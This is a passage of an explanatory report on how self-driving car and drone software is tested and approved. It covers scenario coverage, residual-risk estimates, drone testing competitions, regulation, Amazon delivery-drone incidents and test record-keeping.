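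4. In every group, Waymo's car had to have no more collisions than NIEON and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury. For adult pedestrians and cyclists, "likely" meant a probability of at least 10%, while for children the threshold was 1.5%.

The car met these criteria. Waymo also repeated about 70 of the scenarios on a track with soft dummies and reported at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. When it ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision scores usually varied by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group.

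The comparison by group allows the car to do worse than NIEON in individual scenarios. A group contains about 370 scenarios on average. If NIEON crashed in 60 of them, the car could also crash in 60 and pass, even if NIEON would have avoided 20 of those crashes. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON always picks the best manoeuvre. That is reasonable, but good results elsewhere in the group could hide a specific fault. The paper does not give collision counts for each group, so outsiders can't check how close the car came to failing.

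Counting crashes can mislead. In one group of simulated pedestrian scenarios, a new software release had more collisions than the previous release. The older software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrians, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since the group still met the criteria. The change also affected when NIEON began to react, so the standard was not completely independent of the car.

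Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the tests do not give a crash rate. Waymo used them to check the car's ability to respond to a wide range of conflicts, and used other methods to look for unknown hazards and hardware failures.

### What coverage measures

The value of a set of tests depends on which scenarios it contains. Developers usually describe this with coverage, a measure of how much of the space of possible situations the tests have exercised. They can count several things:

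| What engineers count | What full coverage could mean | What the tests could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| ODD conditions | Rain, darkness and every type of road each appear in at least one test | Rain and darkness together |
| Parameter ranges | Every 10 m band of pedestrian distance contains a test | A failure at particular distances within a band |
| Behaviours | The car and other road users perform every listed manoeuvre | The same manoeuvre at a different speed or moment |

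Random driving in a simulator can leave large gaps even in the first of these. Li and colleagues note that the CARLA simulator's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so randomly chosen routes will rarely include one.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance the European Commission published for manufacturers and authorities, recommends describing scenarios with a list of "descriptors". These cover the ODD and the objects and events a car may meet. Engineers combine descriptors to generate scenarios and add new descriptors when a crash or near miss does not fit the list. The guidance leaves the list to the manufacturer and does not explain how to turn the combinations into a finite set of concrete tests.

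Two sets of tests can have the same coverage but differ greatly in how well they find faults. Suppose low sun slows a car's reaction to 0.9 s, and engineers divide the pedestrian's distance into bands of 10–20 m, 20–30 m and 30–40 m. One team tests at 12, 28 and 38 m and another at 18, 24 and 32 m, so both cover every band.

The first team doesn't find the fault, because the car stops in time at 28 and 38 m, and at 12 m the reference driver crashes too. The second team finds it at 24 m, where the reference driver stops and the car doesn't. The fault appears only at distances between about 22.9 m and 24.9 m, so a test at a random point in the middle band has a 20% chance of finding it. Ten such tests would have an 89% chance.

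Waymo addressed this problem by checking whether its scenarios could distinguish good drivers from slightly worse ones. It varied NIEON's response time and compared failure rates in each safety group. If the differences within a group were not statistically significant, engineers added scenarios to that group. Waymo avoided adding too many scenarios that all versions of NIEON pass or all versions fail, because these contribute little to the check.

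### Dividing up the tests

Engineers must also decide how to divide a fixed number of tests among logical scenarios. Zhao and colleagues compare giving each logical scenario the same number of tests with drawing tests at random from ordinary traffic. They conclude that neither method is always better.

Suppose there are 100 logical scenarios and enough time for 1,000 tests. In one of them, a fault makes the car fail in 5% of versions. Dividing the tests equally gives this scenario ten tests, which have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of finding the fault.

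If the scenario makes up 0.1% of traffic, random sampling tests it about once and has only a 5% chance of finding the fault. If it makes up 20% of traffic, random sampling tests it about 200 times and will almost certainly find the fault. Equal allocation still has only a 40% chance, even though the fault is now 200 times more dangerous because people encounter it 200 times as often. Covering every unusual scenario can therefore leave too few tests for ordinary ones.

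### When can testing stop?

Testers can conveniently stop at 100% coverage, but Zhao and colleagues point out that coverage does not translate into an estimate of safety. Another option is to stop when new tests rarely find new faults. Software engineers can extrapolate this trend with reliability growth models. Zhao and colleagues warn that these models can sometimes be seriously wrong even for a system where they usually work well, and are especially unreliable for software that rarely fails.

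They argue that the decision to stop should depend on residual risk, the risk that remains after testing. If the logical scenarios do not overlap and together cover everything in the ODD, the probability that the car fails in a randomly chosen scenario is

*θ* = *θ*₁*p*₁ + *θ*₂*p*₂ + … + *θ*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where *θ*ᵢ is the probability of failure in logical scenario *i* and *p*ᵢ is that scenario's share of ordinary traffic. To estimate *θ*, engineers need to know how often each scenario occurs as well as how the car performs in it.

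Suppose a car passes all 300 tests in each of 100 logical scenarios, with versions of each scenario drawn at random according to how often they occur in traffic. By the zero-failure formula used for road miles, its failure rate in each scenario is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If one scenario makes up 20% of traffic, failures in that scenario alone could affect up to 0.2% of the situations the car meets, or one in 500. If the same 30,000 passes came from randomly sampled traffic, they would show with the same confidence that the total failure rate is below about one in 10,000.

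Developers then need a target to compare with the residual risk. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to set this target themselves, taking into account crash data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art, where available. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. At an average speed of 50 km/h, this is one death per 500 million km. Ciuffo and colleagues emphasise that the figure is only an example and that manufacturers can use other measures, such as injuries or collisions.

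Demonstrating this on the road would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, according to the zero-failure formula. To use scenario tests instead, engineers need to convert the target into a failure rate per scenario. Suppose a car encounters 100 scenarios an hour and one failure in 1,000 kills someone. The target then allows one failure per million scenarios. Engineers could stop after 3 million failure-free tests if the scenarios represent real traffic and the simulator is accurate enough. If one failure in 100 were fatal, they would need 30 million failure-free tests.

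The EU guidance describes three ways to estimate residual risk:

- Engineers can sample scenarios in simulation and weight them by how often they occur.
- They can rerun whole recorded trips with the new software and estimate how often it would have crashed, and how severely.
- They can break a failure into several smaller ones that must happen together, measure how often each occurs and multiply the probabilities.

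Multiplying the probabilities of smaller failures is reliable only if the failures are independent. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if heavy rain affects both sensors, so that the lidar misses 10% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both will fail once in 10,000 encounters, which is 100 times as often.

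### How many surprises are left?

All these calculations assume that engineers have listed the relevant scenarios. They can estimate how much is missing by checking how often a recorded surprise is the first of its kind.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 surprises, meaning events its engineers did not expect, and the engineers have sorted them into kinds. If 40 kinds occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that 40/1,000, or 4%, of future surprises will be of new kinds. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the general formula, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the idea to machine-learning systems, traces it to I. J. Good's 1953 work.

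We can see why the estimate makes sense by removing each of the 1,000 surprises from the record in turn and checking whether the other 999 include another of the same kind. Forty of the surprises have no match, so each of them would have looked new if it had happened last. The next surprise should therefore have about a 4% chance of being new.

The same method can estimate the share of future surprises that will be of kinds engineers have seen only once. If 20 kinds occurred exactly twice, that share is about 2 × 20/1,000 = 4%. Together with the new kinds, about 8% of future surprises will be of kinds that engineers have seen once or never. *Blind-Spot Mass* sets thresholds for the number of examples because a single example may not be enough for a system to work reliably.

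The Good–Turing estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Independent surprises.** If one storm causes 50 similar events, the record contains less information than its size suggests.
- **Stable conditions.** The estimate no longer applies if the fleet moves from Phoenix to Boston, or if a software update changes what surprises the car.
- **Consistent sorting.** If engineers count every type of object falling off a truck as a separate kind, they might have 200 kinds seen once, and the estimate would rise to 20%.
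- **Complete records.** Surprises that neither the car nor a person notices do not enter the calculation.

Even if all these assumptions hold, 4% is the share of surprises that are of a new kind, not a crash rate. If a car records a surprise every 5,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 125,000 miles, and some of these will be harmless. The estimate also doesn't measure how many kinds remain, so it can't show whether rare hazards have a heavy tail. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if they do, finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may be too expensive, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

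Waymo checked its list more directly by reviewing 419 simulated collisions. Each was based on a moment when a test driver had taken over from the car and another road user had started the conflict. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of the collisions (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but measuring how much this improved the list would require a new set of events. The review included only events that ended in a simulated collision, so the 25% is not a general estimate of what was missing.

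### Does passing a hard test mean passing easier ones?

Engineers often test a car on the hardest version of a scenario that it should be able to handle and assume that, if it passes, it would also pass the easier versions. Li and colleagues call an autopilot "rational" if this assumption holds for it. They tested eight openly available autopilots in simulations where the car had to merge, change lanes or cross an intersection while another vehicle approached.

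Five of the eight were not rational. These were Apollo and all four end-to-end systems, which use neural networks for the whole driving task. After passing a hard test, some of them had safety failures when the other vehicles were farther away. These failures occurred in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the affected types of scenario. Apollo also sometimes did not merge even though it had more room than in a test it had passed.

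A second assumption is that a car which completes a manoeuvre safely would also do so if the test started partway through. The assumption failed for all eight autopilots when they accelerated and for seven when they braked. In one case, CARLA's autopilot started at 5 m/s and crossed an intersection ahead of an approaching vehicle. When the test started farther along the same path, at the 6.3 m/s the car had reached there in the first run, the car accelerated less and crashed.

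Apollo needed 26 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when the test started at that speed than when it had braked to that speed from 30 m/s. Much of the difference could be reaction time, because a car that is already braking has already reacted, and 26 m is about 0.95 s of driving at 27.5 m/s. Even so, engineers can't assume that a car that passes from 30 m/s will also pass a test that starts at 27.5 m/s.

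Li and colleagues conclude that current test methods cannot give strong enough guarantees and that developers need to design autopilots to behave more consistently. In one example they give, a test program found 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but the crashes came from only four different situations. Passes could be similarly repetitive, so a large number of scenarios is not in itself good evidence of coverage.

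Existing practice answers part of this critique. Random sampling within a logical scenario doesn't depend on the car being rational, because it bounds the failure rate wherever the failures lie. Reference drivers also help avoid failing a car that should pass. Li and colleagues would exclude other drivers who break traffic rules from the tests, since the car may not be responsible for the crash. Waymo includes drivers who run red lights and uses its NIEON reference driver to judge what the car could have done. Waymo's approach seems better for city streets, where people run red lights and a careful driver can sometimes avoid them.

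Waymo's method is more open to the critique where it uses representative scenarios instead of sampling each range exhaustively. Testing every variation in how objects look could by itself require hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios. Waymo relies on separate perception tests to argue that the car would behave the same way whichever version of an object it encountered. The results from the eight autopilots suggest that developers should check this kind of assumption, although commercial systems may be more consistent than open ones. They can rerun some passed tests with slightly more room, or from several points along the car's path. If the car fails one of these easier versions, the original pass is evidence only about the exact scenario tested.

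## How is drone software tested and approved?

Engineers test drone software with many of the methods they use for self-driving cars, but they have to look for different hazards, and aviation authorities accept different evidence. A self-driving car in difficulty can usually brake and stay where it is, but a drone has to stay in the air until it finds somewhere safe to land.

### What flying changes

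Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs just under 80 lb (36 kg) empty and carries up to 5 lb (2.3 kg), according to Javed in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. Designers can't add sensors as freely as they can on a car, because an extra 0.5 kg sensor would use more than a fifth of that payload and draw power from the battery that keeps the drone in the air. A drone also can't safely shut off its motors after a fault, because a fall from 30 m would end with it hitting the ground at up to 24 m/s.

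Wind can reduce how far a drone can safely go, even when the drone can easily fly in it, because a headwind on the return flight may drain the battery before the drone gets home. A drone that flies at 15 m/s in still air needs 200 s to return from 3 km away. Against a 10 m/s headwind, it covers the ground at only 5 m/s and needs 600 s.

Drones also rely on satellite positioning signals, which buildings can block or distort. An autopilot that loses these signals can briefly estimate the drone's position from its accelerometers, but the errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 m/s² too high, the estimated position is off by ½ × 0.05 × 30² = 22.5 m after 30 s.

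Obstacles can be above or below a drone as well as around it, and some are very thin. In an image from a camera with a 90° field of view and 1,280 pixels across, a cable 1 cm thick near the middle covers one pixel at 6.4 m and less than one beyond that. If the software recognises the cable at 6.4 m, reacts in 0.3 s and slows the drone at 4 m/s², the stopping-distance formula used for cars shows that the drone avoids the cable only if it is flying at about 6 m/s or less. Even that speed is optimistic, because software can rarely recognise anything from a line one pixel wide. If the camera points forwards and the drone is climbing, the cable may not appear in the image at all.

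Before flying a drone outdoors, developers can test it in an enclosed space with nets, tethers and cameras that track its movements. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, recommend this stage after simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests. They describe a 7 × 7 × 4 m indoor testbed at Harbin Institute of Technology. A drone flying at 3 m/s crosses it in just over two seconds, so a space this small is better for testing stability than route planning. Jiang and colleagues add that many commercial developers rely heavily on real flights and often skip the simulation and hardware stages, so a crash may be the first sign of a software bug.

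### Two boxes in the way

The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Testing Competition gives researchers a shared task, which is to write programs, called test generators, to make a drone crash or stray far from its route. The drone runs PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with an add-on called PX4-Avoidance that detects obstacles with a camera and changes the route. Khatiri (2024) describes the first edition of the competition, and ICST's *UAV Testing Competition* sets out the task for 2026.

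Each generator receives a fixed flight mission and places non-overlapping, box-shaped obstacles in a 70 m by 40 m area. Aerialist, a tool introduced in *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist*, then flies the mission in simulation. Under the 2025 rules, a flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 m of a box.

The generator that won both of the 2025 contests comes from Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*. It works as follows:

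1. It picks the part of the route that runs closest to the middle of the area.
2. It places a box across the route at an angle, with a third of the box's length on one side and two-thirds on the other. The box is 20 m high, and the drone may not fly over it. PX4's planner prefers paths that point towards the goal, so the drone goes around the shorter side.
3. It places a second, longer box close to the first and at right angles to it. When the drone turns back towards its goal, this box forces it into an S-shaped path through the gap.
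4. It estimates the drone's path in a simplified simulator and discards layouts in which the drone stays well clear of both boxes.
5. It runs the remaining layouts in the full simulator.

The generator places the boxes at random positions and angles within set ranges, but the researchers based the overall layout on their knowledge of the planner. This makes the generator efficient at exposing one weakness but unlikely to find others.

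A full simulation can take several minutes, so the simplified simulator keeps PX4's real planner but replaces the physics of flight with a few rules, such as a top speed of 3 m/s and a maximum turning rate of 13.5° per second. The planner needs about 8 ms to choose each step, and the simulator then moves the drone as if 100 ms had passed, which makes it roughly ten times faster than the full version. Errors in these rules can make the generator discard a dangerous layout, but they can't produce a false alarm in the final results because the full simulator checks every layout that the generator keeps.

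In the competition, a flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 m of a box, 2 points within 1 m and 1 point within 1.5 m. Organisers average the points over three runs, multiply by 10, and divide by the flight time in minutes and by the square of the number of boxes. A three-minute flight that earns 5 points with two boxes therefore scores 10 × 5/(3 × 4) ≈ 4.2, while the same flight with three boxes scores only 1.9. Simpler layouts, which score higher, make it easier for engineers to work out what went wrong.

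This scoring affected the 2025 results. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) recalculated them in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* and found that 24 of the 57 layouts counted for the winner were dangerous. Another entry, PALM, had 40 dangerous layouts out of 60 but scored lower on all three missions.

### A neural network that predicts near misses

Shrinah and colleagues then replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network. It takes ten numbers describing the size, position and angle of two boxes and predicts how close the drone will come to them. The team trained and checked it on 2,716 full simulations of a drone flying in a straight line. To use it on another mission, they rotate and shift the new route until its main segment matches that line.

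Of 900 full simulations on three competition missions, 375 (42%) were dangerous, compared with about 10% of the randomly generated simulations used to develop the network. But the comparison leaves out the cost of those 2,716 simulations. At the random generator's rate, finding 375 dangerous layouts would take about 3,840 simulations, while the neural network needed 900 plus the original 2,716, or 3,616 in total. The network had therefore only just paid for itself, and it will save much more if engineers keep reusing it. (The random generator's 10% also comes from the straight-line mission, so its rate on the competition missions might be different.)

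The predictions were less accurate on the new missions. The typical error was 0.5 m on the straight-line mission, 0.71 m on a mission that crosses the obstacle area once, 1.35 m on one that crosses it twice, and 1.46 m on one that crosses it three times. An error of 1.46 m is almost as large as the 1.5 m limit. The network uses only one segment of the route, so it can't predict that a drone will pass close to a box on its way back.

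The 2026 competition also rewarded variety, both in the layouts and in the flight paths they produce. Shrinah and colleagues applied these rules to that year's entries and to their own generator:

| Generator | Dangerous layouts among those evaluated | Variety of flight paths on the three missions | Overall rank value (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 4.1, 3.1, 3.1 | 5.50 |
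| Neural network | 58 of 60 | 2.7, 1.4, 2.4 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 23.3, 14.4, 39.6 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 1.0, 2.7, 4.3 | 9.75 |

The neural network produced the highest share of dangerous layouts and the most varied boxes, but the drone flew similar paths around them. TLQD found far fewer dangerous layouts, though it made the drone behave in many more ways. A developer looking for different faults might reasonably prefer TLQD, but nobody has traced these failures to their causes, so it is unclear which generator exposed the most faults.

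The competition covers only a small part of what can go wrong in flight. Its obstacles are large, solid boxes that never move, so a generator could win without testing whether the drone can detect a cable. The generators also can't change the wind, the satellite signal or the drone's settings.

### Hesitation as a warning sign

Simulated flights can also help engineers detect trouble while a drone is in the air. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) noticed in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* that a drone running PX4 often turned one way and then the other before it flew too close to an obstacle. Its only camera faces forwards, so it has to turn to look for a path.

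The team generated about 5,000 simulated flights and trained a neural network on the drone's heading during normal flight. The network compresses each five-second stretch of headings into a few numbers, then reconstructs the headings from them. It does this well for normal flight but badly for erratic turning, so a large reconstruction error signals hesitation. The monitor, called Superialist, averages the error over four overlapping stretches to avoid raising an alarm at every ordinary turn.

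Three of the researchers labelled two sets of flights by hand, which allowed the team to compare hesitation, danger and the monitor's alarms:

| | More varied flights | Flights from an older generator |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Unsafe flights in which the drone hesitated | 16 (64%) | 123 (89%) |
| Hesitant flights that were unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
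| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 (52%) | 120 (87%) |
| Alarms that came during safe flights | 17 of 30 (57%) | 42 of 162 (26%) |

Hesitation is therefore a warning sign, but a drone can also fly into danger without hesitating. The monitor performed worse on the more varied flights, which suggests that its better results on the older flights were partly due to those flights being similar to one another.

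The first alarm came on average 50 s before the drone got within 1 m of an obstacle in the varied flights, and 42 s before in the others. These averages may overstate how much time a pilot usually has to step in, because long hesitations can raise them a lot. In one flight, the first alarm came about 90 s after takeoff and the drone entered the unsafe area at around 300 s.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in service. The monitor raised an alarm in about 10% of the safe flights in both sets, although these flights were deliberately difficult. Suppose it raised false alarms in only 1% of ordinary deliveries, and one flight in 10,000 were unsafe. A fleet making 6,000 flights a day, about as many as Amazon's, would have 60 false alarms a day and one correct alarm every two days. Pilots who receive more than 100 false alarms for each correct one may stop taking the alarms seriously.

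### Bad settings and badly timed commands

A drone can also fail in open air because of a setting or a command. PX4 has hundreds of settings, including the maximum climb rate, the maximum tilt, and the height at which the drone flies home after losing contact. A value that works in one place may be dangerous in another. If an operator sets the return height to 20 m and then flies near 25 m trees, the drone may hit one while carrying out its safety procedure correctly.

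Engineers search for such problems by fuzzing, which means running software with large numbers of altered inputs and watching for faulty behaviour. A fuzzing program can change an autopilot setting in flight, send a "land" command during a turn, or cut off the satellite signal just as the drone switches flight modes. The autopilot should either handle the change or reject it.

The program also has to detect failures, many of which don't end in a crash. Engineers can turn the autopilot's manual into rules, for instance that a drone must climb to its return height before heading home. The program then scores each run by how close the drone came to breaking a rule, as in the falsification methods used for cars.

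Testers cannot try every combination of a drone's settings. Even 500 settings form 124,750 pairs, before varying the values or the moment of the change. Shrinah and colleagues describe SaFliTe, which narrows the search by using a language model to predict which tests will be interesting, given the safety goals and the drone's current state. This may help a fuzzing program reach unusual situations sooner, but the model's predictions could also steer it away from faults that nobody has written about.

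### Stress testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them how to avoid it.

Airliners have long carried TCAS, which follows rules written by engineers. The newer ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table, which a computer calculates in advance by weighing the risk of a collision against unnecessary alerts. No engineer chooses the individual entries, so reading the design doesn't reveal where the advice might fail.

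The researchers simulated encounters between aircraft and let the search program vary the aircraft's manoeuvres. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other, the usual definition of a near midair collision. A typical failure might begin when one aircraft changes its climb rate just after ACAS X has chosen its advice. The researchers also used the differential version of the method to search for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS did not.

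Engineers have since developed versions of ACAS X for drones. Test results for crewed aircraft don't transfer directly, because a drone's autopilot can follow the system's advice immediately, while a pilot needs several seconds. A small drone may also be able to turn sharply but be too slow to get out of an aeroplane's way. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests with the drone's own speed, climb rate and sensors.

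### What authorities accept

European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for many flights that are too risky for the basic drone rules but don't need the full certification required for airliners. SORA assesses the whole planned operation, so an operator may need much stronger evidence to fly the same drone over a city than over farmland.

Version 2.5 of SORA assigns ground risk class 6 to a drone 2 m across that flies at up to 30 m/s over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. Low-level airspace over a built-up area has the second-highest of four air risk levels, and the two ratings together give an assurance level of V on a scale from I to VI. If the operator adds a parachute and provides strong evidence that it works, the ground risk falls by two classes and the assurance level falls to IV.

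Each assurance level has a target for how often the operator may lose control of the drone, such as once per 10,000 flight hours at level IV and once per 100,000 at level V. Demonstrating these two targets with 95% confidence through flights alone would take about 30,000 and 300,000 hours without a loss of control, according to the zero-failure formula used for road miles. A good parachute that lowers the required level from V to IV can therefore reduce the flying needed by about 270,000 hours. Operators can also rely on design standards, procedures and training, and at the lower levels they may simply declare that they meet some of the requirements.

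In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified some drone designs through durability and reliability tests. The manufacturer flies the drone for an agreed number of hours, which depends on how many people live below its routes. The flights must cover the full range of permitted conditions, including the worst combinations of wind, temperature and weight. The drone must not crash, lose control, leave its permitted area or make an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. Once the tests begin, the manufacturer has to report every flight, so it can't leave out unsuccessful ones.

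These flights test the whole drone, which is useful because failures often involve both hardware and software. But they provide limited evidence about rare events. After a thousand hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that failures happen less than about once every 330 hours. The drone may also never have encountered a cable or a crane in that time.

Another approach, called run-time assurance, is to let complex software fly the drone while simpler software monitors it. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes this approach. If the monitor detects that the drone is about to break a safety limit, a switch transfers control to a backup that engineers can test thoroughly.

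Suppose a drone flies towards the edge of its permitted area at 15 m/s. If it reacts in 0.3 s and slows at 4 m/s², it needs about 33 m to stop. The monitor calculates this distance many times a second and switches to a simple braking program when the edge is 33 m away, plus a margin for wind. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor locates the drone correctly and that stopping there is safe, but not that the planner would always have turned in time. Superialist would make a poor monitor of this kind, since it missed 13% of the unsafe flights in one set and 48% in the other.

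### The American rule for longer flights

The FAA's current rules for small drones, Part 107, normally require a pilot to keep the drone in sight. Companies that want to fly farther need a waiver or another form of approval. Amazon's Prime Air, for example, is certified under Part 135, according to Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026). *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) explains that a new rule, Part 108, could make such flights routine. The FAA's 2025 proposal would let manufacturers declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards, so the tests in those standards would be very important.

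On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House office that reviews regulations (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, with a deadline later that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The main dispute over testing is about crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports that pilots' groups want drones to detect every aircraft, while some drone companies warn that a broad requirement would be complex and restrictive. Amazon's Prime Air took the stricter view and left an industry group over the issue. The company says it has tested its own detection system in more than 70,000 flights, according to Gamereactor's *Amazon drone unit quits industry group over safety dispute*.

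The number of aircraft the drones met matters more than the number of flights. If one flight in 1,000 had a close encounter, 70,000 flights would include about 70. If the drones avoided the other aircraft in all 70, that would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails in fewer than about 4% of encounters. Simulations, like those used for ACAS X, can test many more encounters, but they depend on an accurate model of how the drone's sensors perform.

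### Rain, cranes and cables

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed in the rain at the company's test site in Oregon. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that rain had disturbed their lidar readings, causing the software to register a landing and switch off the motors in midair. A software update shortly before the crashes had made the readings more vulnerable to rain. The MK30 also lacked the mechanical switches that an earlier model used to confirm contact with the ground.

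In the terms used for cars, rain was the triggering condition, and the weakness was a landing decision that relied too much on one kind of sensor. A monitor that compared the lidar readings with air pressure could have detected that the drones were still high above the ground. The crashes are also a good reason to rerun old weather tests after every update, and to test in bad weather where nobody can get hurt.

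On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the boom of a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, both opened investigations, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025). A crane can appear overnight, so a map of permanent buildings won't include it. Drones in a fleet also share software and maps, so an obstacle that one drone fails to avoid is likely to endanger the next.

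The following month, an MK30 caught an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery. One of its six propellers became tangled, the motors shut down, and the drone came down under control. The FAA investigated the incident, but the NTSB did not. "This was not a crash," Amazon said in The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*, because the drone had made a "Safe Contingent Landing" as designed. Amazon has a point about the landing, but the drone still failed to avoid the cable, and a developer should count that as a failure even when the backup works.

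A very similar strike ended worse on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, Michigan. An MK30 had just delivered shampoo to a backyard when it hit a fibre-optic cable on its way up and lost a propeller. It wobbled out of control, damaged a neighbour's garage roof and got tangled in power lines, but nobody was injured. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reports that the customer told a local station he had seen that the drone was under a wire and would hit it as it rose.

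Amazon said that the drone "landed on a resident's garage". It also said that such incidents are extremely rare and that it investigates every delivery that doesn't go as planned. The FAA opened an investigation, and its preliminary report gives no cause. Infobae reported on 25 November that the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate, while Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) describes both agencies as investigating.

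Amazon says its drones can detect obstacles that don't appear in satellite images, including clotheslines, according to Arab48's *السلطات الأميركية تحقق في سقوط مسيّرة توصيل تابعة لـ"أمازون" فوق منزل* (2026). Two cable strikes during climbs, a year apart, suggest that the drones can still miss some obstacles, perhaps because they cannot see well enough above themselves. Michael Healander, whose company helps coordinate drone traffic, including Amazon's, told Javed that some places are not mapped well enough and the remedy was "probably more detection on the aircraft itself".

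Engineers could test this directly by hanging cables of different thicknesses above a delivery spot and sending the drone up from below, in bright sun, at dusk and in rain. As a simple precaution, they could also have the drone leave by the path it used to descend, since that path was clear on the way down. Wind could still push it sideways into a cable.

Amazon's claim that incidents are extremely rare is plausible but hard to check. Arab48 also mentions a collision with an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026, which makes two known collisions that year. Amazon says it delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in the same period. If it delivered 500,000, the rate was about one collision per 250,000 deliveries, but with only two events the true rate could be anywhere from one in 70,000 to one in 2 million. At 6,000 flights a day, a rate of one in 250,000 would mean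 about nine collisions a year.

The real number may be higher, because the FAA told Javed that operators only have to report incidents that cause a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. A drone that clips a cable and flies on may never appear in public records, even though engineers could learn just as much from that incident. Amazon itself reported the Waco strike to the FAA.

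### When the operator sets it up wrong

Good software can't make a flight safe if someone gives it the wrong instructions. In December 2024, a drone at a holiday show in Orlando, Florida, hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The NTSB published its final report in September 2026 and found several preventable errors, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

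The show's flight area was 59 ft (18 m) out of position, which brought the drones closer to the audience. The pilot also failed to update the geofence, the virtual boundary drones are supposed to stay inside, so the safety buffer was smaller than the company's rules required. He continued the show after losing control of 43 drones. The drone that hit the boy was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s), fast enough to cover 18 m in 0.9 s.

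The misplaced flight area and the outdated geofence were set-up errors. Software that kept every drone inside the boundary it received would pass its tests, but if that boundary was wrong, the drones could still fly too close to the crowd. The loss of control is a separate problem, and engineers need the flight logs to determine whether the settings, the software or the hardware caused it. Software caused the Oregon crashes by switching off the motors when it should have kept them running.

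Sky Elements, the company that ran the show, agreed with the findings. It now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent checks of the show's settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. These changes address the set-up errors, but they still rely partly on people following procedures, and the company says people did not follow them that night. Software could also compare the geofence with the planned show and prevent the motors from starting if the two don't match. Engineers can test this safeguard by deliberately loading the wrong geofence, in a simulator or on an empty field.

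## How is the testing recorded for later review?

Developers record each test of a vehicle and use the results as evidence in a safety case. Regulators and crash investigators depend on these records because they usually were not present at the tests.

### One test, item by item

Take the earlier case of a pedestrian who steps out 24 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s. In a simulated run with the sun low behind her, the car reacts in 0.9 s and hits her at 3.5 m/s. The reference driver would have stopped, so the car fails. The record could look like this (the entries are illustrative):

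| Item | Entry | What a reviewer could not check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario file | PED-0417, version 3, with checksum | Where the pedestrian started and how low the sun was |
| Driving software and map | Release 8.2, May map | Whether cars on the road run the software that took the test |
| Simulator | Version 5.1 | Whether a later pass comes from better software or an easier simulator |
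| Random seed | 20931, one of 20 runs | Whether the run is repeatable, and whether there were worse ones |
| Pass criterion | No collision that the 0.75 s reference driver avoids | Whether the developer chose the rule after seeing the result |
| Result | Fail, impact at 3.5 m/s | Whether the car narrowly failed or never braked |
| Reviewer | Name and date | Whether anyone besides the tester examined the run |
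| Linked defect | D-112, late detection in low sun, fixed in release 8.3 | Whether the developer repeated the test after the repair |

The checksum is a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. If anyone edits the file, the code changes, so a reviewer can tell whether "version 3" is still the file used to test the car.

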